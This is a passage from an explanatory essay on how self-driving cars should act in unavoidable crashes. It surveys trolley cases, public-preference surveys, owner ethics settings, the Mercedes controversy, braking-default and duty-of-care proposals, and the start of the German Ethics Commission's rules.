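In 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%), the program chose the action that would harm the fewest pedestrians. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on a reward they had written, its accuracy rose to a peak of 90.3%. A "Kantian" version learned its task easily because the right answer was always to stay on course. The team used it only to check that the training worked.

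Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the program learned these preferences accurately. In their view, a machine trained on human feedback learns ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

The results do not support such a strong conclusion. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, and the program trained on human feedback never chose it. It did swerve right, so a bias against swerving cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also describes the reward model as having fitted noise in the human preferences, which would mean that it failed to learn what the students wanted. An untrained program that always swerved left would have been correct in about half of the scenarios. The two accuracy figures are also not strictly comparable, since a single run through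 40 scenarios can give 90% or 92.5%, but not 90.3%.

The study had only two raters, so it cannot show what people in general prefer, as its authors acknowledge. But it does show that when a program departs from the intended rule, a developer cannot tell from its score whether the program has learned a human value or a mistake.

### Is the popular choice the right one?

All of these systems assume that a car should do what people prefer. The British philosopher John Harris rejected this assumption in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). As he described the reasoning behind the Moral Machine, researchers find out which deaths the public would prefer, present the result as popular agreement, treat the agreement as moral permission, and then program cars to kill accordingly. Harris thought every step failed. Even a very large majority in favour of sparing executives would not make it right to run over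 homeless people, and the people who lose such a vote have not agreed to die.

The Moral Machine team could reply that they never said a majority makes something right, only that policymakers should know what the majority thinks. This answers Harris's charge against them, but not against a system that turns votes directly into instructions. A car using Noothigattu and colleagues' system would take whichever option ranked highest in the average model of voters' preferences, even if the voters had bad reasons for those preferences.

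Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a middle way in 2021, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. In John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues adapted this to public policy. They would first "launder" public preferences by removing those that come from bias or a badly designed survey. They would then compare the rest with moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. A policy has the most support when it fits both the public's remaining preferences and these theories.

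Paulo and Kirchmair adopt this method in their book and add human rights as a tie-breaker. The method gives fairly clear answers to some questions in this debate. The preference for saving high-status people fails both tests, because it disappears when people can choose to treat everyone equally and none of the main theories would support it. Saving the larger group is popular with the public and fits theories that minimise harm, but it fits less well with a rule against steering towards uninvolved bystanders.

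Age is harder because both the surveys and the theories disagree about it. Someone who wants to save the most years of life would save the child, while someone who thinks every life has equal worth would not choose by age. Human rights could settle the disagreement, since a right not to suffer discrimination counts against ranking people by age.

This method answers Harris's main complaint, because a majority alone can no longer make a policy right. But the people who run the process have a lot of power, because they decide which preferences are biased and which theories are serious. Both decisions require moral judgments that the method was meant to provide. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair do not say how to weigh public opinion against theory when the two conflict. Human rights may not always break a tie, either. Faulhaber and colleagues note that German law forbids placing a value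 on human life, which on a strict reading would rule out favoring larger groups as well as the young.

Hölzer would also filter out survey preferences that are technically unrealistic. Current cars cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, so a car may be unable to follow a preference for saving the larger group. A car can also treat people unequally without being instructed to. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, so a car that ignored age might hit them more often. To correct this, developers have to label children separately in the training data and check how well the car detects them.

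## Letting owners or makers choose

Programming cars to follow the popular choice would still override riders who disagreed with it. Some philosophers and lawyers would instead let a car's owner or rider decide, through an ethics setting that controls how far the car favours its occupants over other people. If riders are not given this setting, the companies that write the software will make the choice.

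### Riders and patients

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, argued in a Robohub article that the rider should choose. He described the choice between hitting the child and hitting the wall as an end-of-life decision for the person in the car. Doctors leave such decisions to patients, including whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated. A doctor who overrides a patient's decision is being paternalistic, and Millar thinks the same of a designer who fixes the answer in code. An elderly rider might always choose to die rather than hit a child, and an animal lover might choose the wall to spare a deer. Millar considers both choices reasonable because he thinks the problem has no right answer.

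Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, gives the example of a woman dying of cancer who wants her implanted defibrillator switched off so that it will not shock her as she dies. Her doctor refuses, so the device will still give her treatment she has rejected. Millar thinks designers could settle minor matters without asking users, just as a nurse can choose among suitable drugs once a patient has agreed to a course of treatment. He would also rule out some user preferences, such as wanting a car programmed to swerve only to avoid men.

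Millar cites a poll about the tunnel problem in which 77% of participants said engineers had no moral authority to decide it. But they split almost evenly between leaving the decision to the user and leaving it to policymakers, so the poll supports his doubts about designers better than his preference for letting users decide.

The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, whereas a rider in the tunnel is deciding about the child's life too. Respect for autonomy can justify letting riders choose to hit the wall, but the child has not consented to being hit. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

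Bracanović argues that a selfish setting breaks Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. A customer may use a delivery driver to get a pizza because the driver has agreed to it. But nobody can presume that the driver would also agree to be run over to stop the customer's car from hitting a truck. This objection covers fewer cases than Bracanović suggests. In the truck example, the driver's body stops the car. In the tunnel case, the rider would be just as safe if the child weren't there, so the child's death would be a side effect, like the death of the one man on the track in Foot's tram case.

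### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out how an ethics setting might function and who would be liable for it. Their knob has three positions. The altruist position puts other people first, the egoist position puts the passenger first, and the impartial position counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. In a car with one passenger, the settings lead to these deaths:

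| The car must kill | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Passer-by | Passer-by | Passer-by |
| One pedestrian or its passenger | Passenger | Either, by a default rule or at random | Pedestrian |
| Several pedestrians or its passenger | Passenger | Passenger | Pedestrians |

A passenger could change the setting from one trip to the next, for instance when a child was on board.

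The legal argument for the knob starts from what human drivers may do. Contissa and colleagues think that a driver who did not create the danger could legally stay on course in all three situations. In the first, the driver lets several people die instead of actively killing one. In the other two, the driver can plead necessity, a defence for people who harm someone because they have no other way to escape a serious danger. A programmer faces no such danger and could not justify a decision to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. The knob gives the decision to the passenger, whose life is at stake and who could therefore plead necessity. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, so insurers would presumably charge more for egoist settings.

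Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of another person's. If each path endangers only one of them, the car protects its passenger when

$$x\,p_{\text{passenger}} > (1-x)\,p_{\text{other}}$$

where each p is that person's chance of dying on the path that endangers them. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 0.5 chance of dying and going straight gives a pedestrian a 0.9 chance. With x at 0.6, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 0.7, the right-hand side would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

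At x = 0.99, the passenger's life counts 99 times as much as a pedestrian's. The car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence covers this. They want lawmakers or courts to decide how far a setting may favour the passenger, and a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the passenger.

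The necessity defence may not cover milder settings either, because it normally requires a present danger, and someone who sets the knob before leaving home is not in danger yet. Contissa and colleagues treat the setting as a decision made in advance when they deny passengers the excuse of having merely let the car go straight. They still treat it as an emergency response when a passenger pleads necessity, on the grounds that the passenger's life is at stake and the passenger foresaw this when choosing. But foresight could also count against a passenger who had plenty of time to choose differently.

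### What people approve of and what they would buy

Riders who could choose whom their car protects would probably choose themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they earned 25 cents each.

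| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (182 people) | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 (451 people) | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 (259 people) | How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers, or one that minimises deaths? | Medians of 50 and 19 out of 100 |
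| 4 (267 people) | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Medians of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 (376 people) | Should the law require a car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten people? | Average agreement of about 40 out of 100 |
| 6 (393 people) | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car without such a law, or with one? | Medians of 59 and 21 out of 100 |

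In the third survey, participants imagined riding in the car with another person, such as a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it. The same people answered both questions, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from the last two surveys that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full switch to self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year and that the law would save ten more each year. If the law delayed the switch by even one day, about 27 more people would die, and the law would take almost three years to save that many.

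The surveys are weaker evidence about sales than about moral opinions. Nobody bought anything, every death in the scenarios was certain, and participants had just imagined a car killing them. Real buyers would also think about price and convenience. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the public debate was just beginning when they did the surveys and that opinions might change.

Later evidence suggests that people may be more generous than this. Friderik Klampfer's *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi* (2022) cites a 2018 study by Bergmann and colleagues that used similar traffic scenarios. Participants chose to die in 52% of trials when this would save two people, 63% when it would save four, and about 70% when it would save five or more. Klampfer infers that Bonnefon and colleagues greatly underestimated how many people would willingly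 buy a car that minimises harm. The study does not show this, because it asked people to choose what to do in a dilemma, not which car to buy. Bonnefon's participants also approved of self-sacrifice until they had to think about buying the car.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that free choice would leave riders worse off by their own standards. In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their article, Pan (2022) gives the totals from their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose two are in one car and the third is alone in the other, and a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars. If the law makes both cars minimise harm, only the lone traveller dies. If both cars are selfish, the outcome depends on which one can steer out of danger. If each car is equally likely to escape, the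 average is 1.5 deaths.

The table extends the example to show what one person gains by choosing a setting. It gives your chance of dying in such a crash if you are equally likely to be any of the three people.

| | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **You minimise harm** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **You are selfish** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Suppose your car's setting is selfish and everyone else's minimises harm. Two-thirds of the time you are in the fuller car, which both settings protect. The other third of the time you are alone, and your setting saves you only if your car is the one that can steer clear, which is half the time. Your risk is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

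Whatever the others do, the selfish setting cuts your risk by 1/6. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 1/2, when it could have been 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller expected even generous owners to turn selfish once they saw others taking advantage of them, and concluded that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm.

Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on people not knowing which seat they will be in. Someone who always drives alone would die in all of these crashes if every car minimised harm, but in only half of them if every car protected its own occupants. Such a person has no selfish reason to want the mandatory setting. Gogoll and Müller did notice that their rule would reward people for sharing cars. Pedestrians also complicate the argument because they have no setting to choose. They would benefit from the rule, but a rider who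 rarely walks has little to gain by agreeing to protect them.

### Limiting what buyers can choose

Klampfer ranks the four outcomes in the same order and thinks society can escape the dilemma if it is willing to limit consumer choice. A selfish car makes its owner safer by increasing the danger to everyone else, who had no say in the purchase. Governments already impose emission limits and compulsory inspections on cars for similar reasons. Klampfer therefore thinks a ban on selfish cars would be legitimate, and adds that it would not take away anything people already own. But as Klampfer acknowledges, most governments allow the sale of large SUVs, which are also more dangerous to other road users.

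One defence of selfish cars draws on the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that five deaths are worse than one. If he was right, a buyer does nothing wrong by choosing a car that saves one passenger and kills five pedestrians. Klampfer replies that the people in a crash often do not have equal claims to protection, because some of them helped to create the danger. Taurek's reasoning also does not justify a selfish car, because it suggests tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and a selfish car gives the pedestrians no chance.

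If Bonnefon and colleagues are right about buyers, a ban on selfish cars may still be unwise, and Klampfer would accept such cars for their general safety. But Klampfer thinks Bonnefon and colleagues overlooked the options between a ban and a free market. Governments could subsidise cars that minimise harm, charge them lower tolls or make harm minimisation the default setting. The software could also favour the passenger slightly. Klampfer considers this morally acceptable, and it should make the cars easier to sell.

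The financial incentive might not have to be large. Suppose a rider has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in a crash like the one in the payoff table. The selfish setting would reduce the rider's annual risk of death by one in six million. Goodall cited an official American figure of $9.4 million per death prevented, which makes that reduction worth about $1.60 a year. A small insurance discount could outweigh it if buyers thought in these terms. Bonnefon and colleagues expected that they wouldn't, because dilemmas are vivid enough to influence people's decisions more than such rare events should.

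### The Mercedes statement

*Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reported that the company's future self-driving cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. "Save the one in the car," Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show in October 2016. He argued that the car could sacrifice its occupants to save other people but could not know what would happen to those people afterwards, so it should save the people it was sure of saving.

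Klampfer lists the greater certainty of saving the passenger among the unsound arguments for selfish cars. A certain rescue is worth more than an uncertain one only if the numbers of people who could be saved are similar. If protecting the passenger saves one life for certain, and swerving gives each of ten pedestrians who would otherwise die a 50% chance of survival, swerving saves five lives on average.

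Mercedes soon withdrew the position. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, then the parent company. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow a decision in favour of one person and against another. The company said it had never made such a decision in favour of occupants. It also said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words, but it did not supply them. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that it had not heard of any error.

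Jalopnik thought either choice would hurt the company. Protecting occupants would make people picture expensive cars running over poorer pedestrians, and protecting pedestrians would mean telling customers that their own car might kill them. Contissa and colleagues expect the market to favour cars that protect occupants, because occupants choose which car to buy or rent.

Kirchmair argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make these choices. The law lets people make life-or-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, and a company planning a product is not in an emergency. He cites the original Mercedes announcement as the kind of thing the law must stop. His argument applies equally to an owner who sets an ethical knob in advance, so it also counts against Millar's solution. Every manufacturer has to choose some cost function, so the argument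 is strongest against an explicit policy of putting customers first.

Even a manufacturer that follows the law keeps some discretion. In Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress*, an employee explains that programmers could not simply load the German Road Traffic Act into a car. Lawyers, developers and safety specialists at the company spent months working out how a car should apply each rule in the Act.

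## Braking, keeping to the traffic code and not designing for dilemmas

Moral theories, opinion surveys and ethics settings all supply instructions for a crash the car cannot avoid. Many engineers and some philosophers think designers should not write such instructions. They regard trolley cases as a distraction and would have the car keep to the traffic code and brake hard when a collision threatens. Some of their reasons are much weaker than others.

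### What trolley cases leave out

In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids questioned the comparison between trolley cases and car crashes. The passer-by at the switch knows exactly what will happen, but a car's software has to rely on estimates. Philosophers who discuss the switch set legal responsibility aside, which nobody can do after a real crash. The passer-by also decides alone and on the spot, whereas companies, engineers and regulators decide together, long before any crash, how a car will behave.

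Thought experiments can easily include uncertainty. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends suggest a switch with only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. Throwing it would lead to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 deaths on average, compared with five if nobody throws it, so most people who would throw a reliable switch would probably throw this one too. A thought experiment could also specify what the person at the switch would be legally liable for.

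Real crashes immediately raise the question of who is responsible. Nyholm recounts that Google accepted part of the blame when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, while Tesla denied any blame for a fatal Autopilot crash later that year. After one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the company offered her family a settlement. Responsibility may also affect who has the best claim to protection. Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both point out that everyone on the trolley tracks is equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness often creates the danger. A designer who copied a verdict from a trolley case would miss that difference. A survey can include it, as the Moral Machine did by making some of its pedestrians jaywalkers.

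The point about advance decisions is harder to answer. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's list of what trolley cases usually assume: the person deciding is an individual rather than an institution, the decision happens once, and nobody asks what would follow if the same principle governed many cases. Software does govern many cases, and a swerve onto the pavement that might be excusable once looks different as a policy for every car. However, a thought experiment can also be about a policy, as Kamm's self-driving ambulance case was.

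These differences mean that verdicts about trolley cases can't be copied straight into software. The cases still have some use, and Nyholm himself now thinks the comparison helps at least indirectly, because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes.

Keeling makes a stronger defence of trolley cases. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which physicists use although no real gas obeys it exactly. The cases help people work out what they care about, even though they do not predict what cars will meet. In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair similarly call thought experiments a "laboratory of the mind", where philosophers can examine one moral issue without the clutter of a real accident. Hölzer objects that they set probabilities aside to defend trolley cases, then give lawmakers practical advice, including that "probabilities matter". The objection is fair. An idealised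 case can help someone decide whether the number of people harmed matters at all, but it leaves out uncertainty, and an engineer also has to know how far to trust a doubtful estimate.

Hölzer adds that the conclusions drawn from trolley cases are not stable. In 2008 Thomson gave up her view that a bystander may turn the trolley. If she was right to do so, one of the main reasons for letting a car swerve to save the larger group no longer holds. But she changed her mind about the bystander, and a self-driving car is more like the driver in Foot's version of the case.

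### Ordinary driving matters more

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ethicists should pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Cars face these situations constantly, and each involves a trade-off between safety and mobility.

Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans at 50 km/h when a child steps out 10 metres ahead. If the car brakes at once at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, it needs 12 metres to stop and hits the child at about 21 km/h. At 40 km/h it would stop in less than 8 metres. The choice of speed therefore affects the child more than the rule for unavoidable crashes does.

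The novelist Dorothy Allison made a similar point about lifeboats. When philosophers asked her whether to use the only boat to save one person or five, she refused to answer and said the proper question was why there were not more boats. The philosopher Allen Wood applied this to trolleys, and Roff applies it to cars. Asking that question is good advice for a designer, but it does not settle what to do once people are in danger, and some crashes will happen however careful the designers are.

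Himmelreich also argued that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is going too fast to make a meaningful choice, but that is too strong. In the example, the car has about 0.7 seconds before it reaches the child, and a planner that runs ten times a second can compare the car's limited options several times before then.

Himmelreich's remaining objections are about who should decide. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises his objections that trolley cases suit only a top-down approach to design, and that they treat a problem that needs a political solution as a purely moral one. People will go on disagreeing about ethics, so he wants a political process that produces rules they can all accept. This limits what philosophers can settle for everybody else, but politicians would still have to decide what cars should do.

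### Learned systems are not programmed case by case

Roff's objection comes from the mathematics of planning. She expects self-driving cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the whole situation. The car assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, with every observation.

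Suppose it gives a 10% chance to there being a child behind a van. Its sensors then pick up a moving shape, which they would do 80% of the time if a child were there and 10% of the time if not. The new probability is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The car acts on such beliefs according to a policy π, which it chooses to maximise its expected reward over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

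Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A car like this might slow slightly at 10% and brake at 47%. It makes a long series of small decisions, none of which resembles the choice at the switch in the trolley problem.

The car learns its policy from experience. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. To teach a car what to do in a trolley case, engineers would have to put it through hundreds or thousands of similar episodes and tell it each time which outcome was right. Roff writes that "the math cannot help" if they do not know the right answer.

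Basl and Behrends describe two programmers who disagree about this training. One wants to devote half the data to unavoidable crashes because getting them right is so important. The other wants to leave them out because training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or lead it into more crashes. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary crashes involving a fleet kill 1,000 people a year and dilemmas kill 20. If the special training halved deaths in dilemmas but made ordinary driving 2% more dangerous, it would save 10 lives and cause 20 deaths. Someone who wanted to save the most lives should therefore refuse the training, even if the car then sometimes hit five people instead of one.

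For learned systems, this argument does rule out using the dilemma as a design case. Even if the car should hit one person instead of five, it doesn't follow that engineers should train it to do so. The argument doesn't challenge any moral principle, since both programmers could be trying to save the most lives.

It also depends on a trade-off that some designs avoid. The Munich planner scores paths with a formula that engineers can read and change. Mbrice and colleagues' program works only in emergencies, so its training need not affect ordinary driving, although a false alarm would. Roff's formula still contains R, so somebody has to decide how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a wall. She agrees that engineers should have to explain the objectives they choose.

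### Testing for common sense

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and three colleagues went further in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), arguing that the dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and that nobody should base engineering or policy on them.

De Freitas and another group then proposed an alternative in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*. A driving test covers only a few situations, and examiners presume that a human who passes has enough common sense to cope with the rest. De Freitas and colleagues think examiners should not presume this of a self-driving car. They would still test how a car responds to hard situations, but would adapt the situations so that regulators and engineers can use them, and make the results part of testing on the rules of the road. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas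 instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, the car should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

A test like this would catch many failures that a trolley case would miss, such as a car stopping dead for a plastic bag. But the six criteria can conflict. A car that brakes sharply for every doubtful shape is safer for pedestrians but less comfortable for its passengers. The word "safe" also doesn't specify whose safety comes first, so whoever sets the pass mark will have to decide.

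### The duty of care

Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes once designed a planner with Thornton that treated traffic law as a cost, but he has since given the law a larger role. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes a project with Ford that started from the company's policy of always following the law. He argues that traffic codes, appeal rulings and instructions to juries already form a social contract between road users. Under this contract, road users owe one another a duty of care. That normally means obeying the traffic code, and they may depart from it only when necessary to avoid a collision. In Gerdes's view, a car that crosses a double yellow line to miss a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way has violated the code but has not broken the law.

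A car that always meets its duty of care will collide with something only when another person fails in theirs, or when a part breaks, a tree falls or a sinkhole opens. If somebody runs a red light, the car still owes them care and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but "without dragging anybody else into it". In the earlier case with three options, two pedestrians have stepped into the road, while the cyclist and the car's occupant have done nothing wrong. Under Gerdes's rule, the car brakes without comparing anyone's chance of dying.

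The rule has several advantages. A car following it does not have to predict injuries, which Gerdes thinks no car could do reliably in the time available. Careful road users would know that a self-driving car will not swerve into them to save somebody else. Engineers can also turn most of the rule into simple requirements, such as a safe following distance and a reasonable speed. Gerdes warns that a company whose car killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability.

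Gerdes's approach does not avoid trolley cases as fully as it seems to. It relies on the difference between involved and uninvolved people. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue, according to Nyholm, that this difference already appears in the early trolley papers by Foot and Thomson.

The rule also doesn't settle some cases. If the brakes fail and people are crossing legally on every path, the car has the same duty to all of them, and none of them created the danger. If a cyclist and a pedestrian have both ignored a red light, both are involved in creating the danger. A small child who runs into the road has created the danger in one sense, but few people would say she had failed in a duty.

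Companies say that they do not program cars for trolley cases, and Gerdes thinks that is reasonable. But he also concedes to his opponents that a car in a dilemma "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether or not anyone designed it to, and that it is fair to ask what it would do. The public seems to agree. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, researchers asked 1,006 people to divide 100 points among ten technical, legal and ethical challenges. The dilemma received the most, an average of 13.8, when an even split would have given it 10. This suggests that a company will have trouble reassuring customers if it refuses to discuss dilemmas, though it does not show that dilemmas matter more to safety than, say, reliable sensors.

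### Crossing a line to pass a cyclist

Gerdes would let a car cross the line to avoid a collision. A more common problem is a slow cyclist the car is in no danger of hitting. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about such a case. A car whose passenger has an important meeting is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

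Several specialists said the car should cross the lines to pass the cyclist, because a car close behind would make the cyclist uncomfortable, a queue would form and passengers would get frustrated. Only one, a specialist in law, said it should stay behind. The researchers had asked what the car would do, so only specialists who volunteered an opinion said what it should do. Some specialists gave safety as a reason for staying behind the cyclist, and others as a reason for passing.

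Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default, but the car may depart from it in limited ways when following the rule would defeat something more important. If strict obedience would interfere with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as it remains fully safe. This last guideline goes further than Gerdes, who would not accept a passenger's meeting as a reason to break the code.

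The "fully safe" condition is difficult to apply because the empty lane may not stay empty. The person most at risk is then an oncoming driver who is obeying the rules. One of the specialists observed that a car required to avoid all risk would never move. The guideline therefore needs a figure for acceptable risk, like the limit in the Munich planner.

The group tried out a simple version in simulation. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, score the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 from three points of view: the cyclist's, the driver's and that of the policymaker who painted the line. The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After t seconds it is

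$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}$$

When any score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new path and can treat the line as less of an obstacle. By this formula, the driver's patience runs out after just under 12 seconds. In the simulation, the car replanned at 11.5 seconds, crossed the line, passed the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. Without the scores, it followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds.

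The car crossed the line because its driver's score had dropped, and the cyclist's score fell briefly as it went past. The constants also reflect a decision about how strictly to apply the law. The policymaker's score falls at a similar rate for every metre the car crosses over the centre line, so the car could go about 1.8 metres over before that score triggered any objection. The researchers acknowledge that the system does not judge whether passing is safe when traffic is coming or a hill blocks the view. That judgement is the hardest part of the manoeuvre for a human too.

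These everyday conflicts support Himmelreich because they are moral choices that don't involve a trolley problem. They also count against the view that keeping to the traffic code would spare designers such choices.

### Braking as the default

The simplest rule in an emergency is to brake. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argued in 2019 that if a car is working normally and someone is already inside its stopping distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, although he wrote his article as a doctoral student and states that the views are his own.

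Hölzer's main argument is that the results of a swerve are uncertain. The car must predict what will happen in the space it enters, including how other road users will react and whether its sensors have missed anyone there. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He thinks a car should be allowed to swerve only if it can reliably estimate these extra risks and show that they are acceptable, and he wants braking to be the default until cars can do this. UN rules for automated lane keeping already require a swerve to be at least as safe as braking.

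In support, he argues that dilemmas would mostly arise because somebody broke the law, and that it seems wrong to move the danger onto people who obeyed it. He also points out that braking fits the rules in Paulo and Kirchmair's own book, which require cars to reduce risk, respect traffic rules and interfere as little as possible.

In the example of the child among the parked vans, braking over 10 metres cuts the car's speed from 50 to 21 km/h and removes 83% of its energy. If the car used all its grip to steer instead, it could move about 2 metres sideways in that distance, and would hit anything there at close to full speed.

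But 2 metres is also roughly enough to miss one child. If the next lane really is empty, swerving could leave her unharmed, while a car that braked in a straight line would still hit her. Davnall's "always" is therefore too strong, and Hölzer's default, which allows for exceptions, is the better rule. Neither argument covers a car whose brakes have failed, as in many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

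### Who bears the harm when the car brakes

Three members of the Moral Machine team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, answered the engineers in a 2019 article, *The trolley, the bull bar, and why engineers should care*. A bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. If enough drivers fit one, more pedestrians die, even though no driver is choosing between two particular people. The three researchers argued that self-driving cars similarly create a statistical version of the trolley dilemma.

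Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year, killing 30 cyclists and ten people in cars. The engineers then move every car slightly further from the cyclist and closer to oncoming traffic, and the yearly deaths change to 20 cyclists and 15 people in cars. The change saves five lives a year overall. It also kills some people who would otherwise have lived, although no car ever faced a dilemma and nobody will ever know which deaths the change caused.

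Most of the objections to trolley cases do not apply to this argument. It does not assume that outcomes are certain, it concerns a policy that institutions set in advance, and it is about ordinary driving, which Himmelreich wanted ethicists to study. It would apply even if crash records showed no true dilemmas. It shows that avoiding trolley cases does not settle who bears the risk, though it does not justify programming cars to choose between cartoon figures.

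A car that only brakes raises the same question, because someone has to decide how sure it must be before it brakes hard. More cars will hit it from behind if it brakes for every shape it is unsure about, but it will hit more pedestrians if it waits until it is nearly certain. The figures below are again invented.

| The car brakes hard when the chance of a person ahead reaches | Pedestrians killed per year | People killed in rear-end crashes per year |
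|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 15 |
| 60% | 30 | 8 |

Once a crash is unavoidable, a braking rule leaves the danger with whoever is already in front. In Millar's tunnel example, the car slows as much as it can and then hits the child. It never swerves into the wall, so the result is the same as under a setting that puts the passenger first, which would suit a manufacturer. Hölzer shares Lin's worry that fewer crashes can hide a shift of harm onto vulnerable road users, and that worry applies to Hölzer's own proposal.

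His best reply is that the alternatives rest on estimates nobody should trust. In the three-option case, braking leads to 0.60 expected deaths and swerving into the cyclist to 0.45. If the true risk to the cyclist were a third higher than the car's estimate, swerving would lead to as many expected deaths as braking, and errors of that size seem likely. With twenty pedestrians in the road instead of two, braking leads to six expected deaths. Hitting the cyclist could kill only one person, so swerving would be worse only if it set off a much larger crash. Hölzer's default could allow an exception in such cases, but somebody would have to decide in advance how large the difference in expected deaths must be.

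## Whether the law should settle the choice in advance

If braking is the default, somebody still has to decide which exceptions to allow, and governments could do so themselves. Germany and the European Union have legislated on unavoidable-harm dilemmas, whereas Britain and the United States rely on general safety rules and the courts. The German and European laws forbid a car to rank people by personal characteristics or to put its occupants first, but they do not settle whether it may hit one person to avoid hitting several.

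### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister set up a commission on the ethics of automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and it published 20 rules in 2017. Kirchmair discusses the ones that bear on dilemmas:

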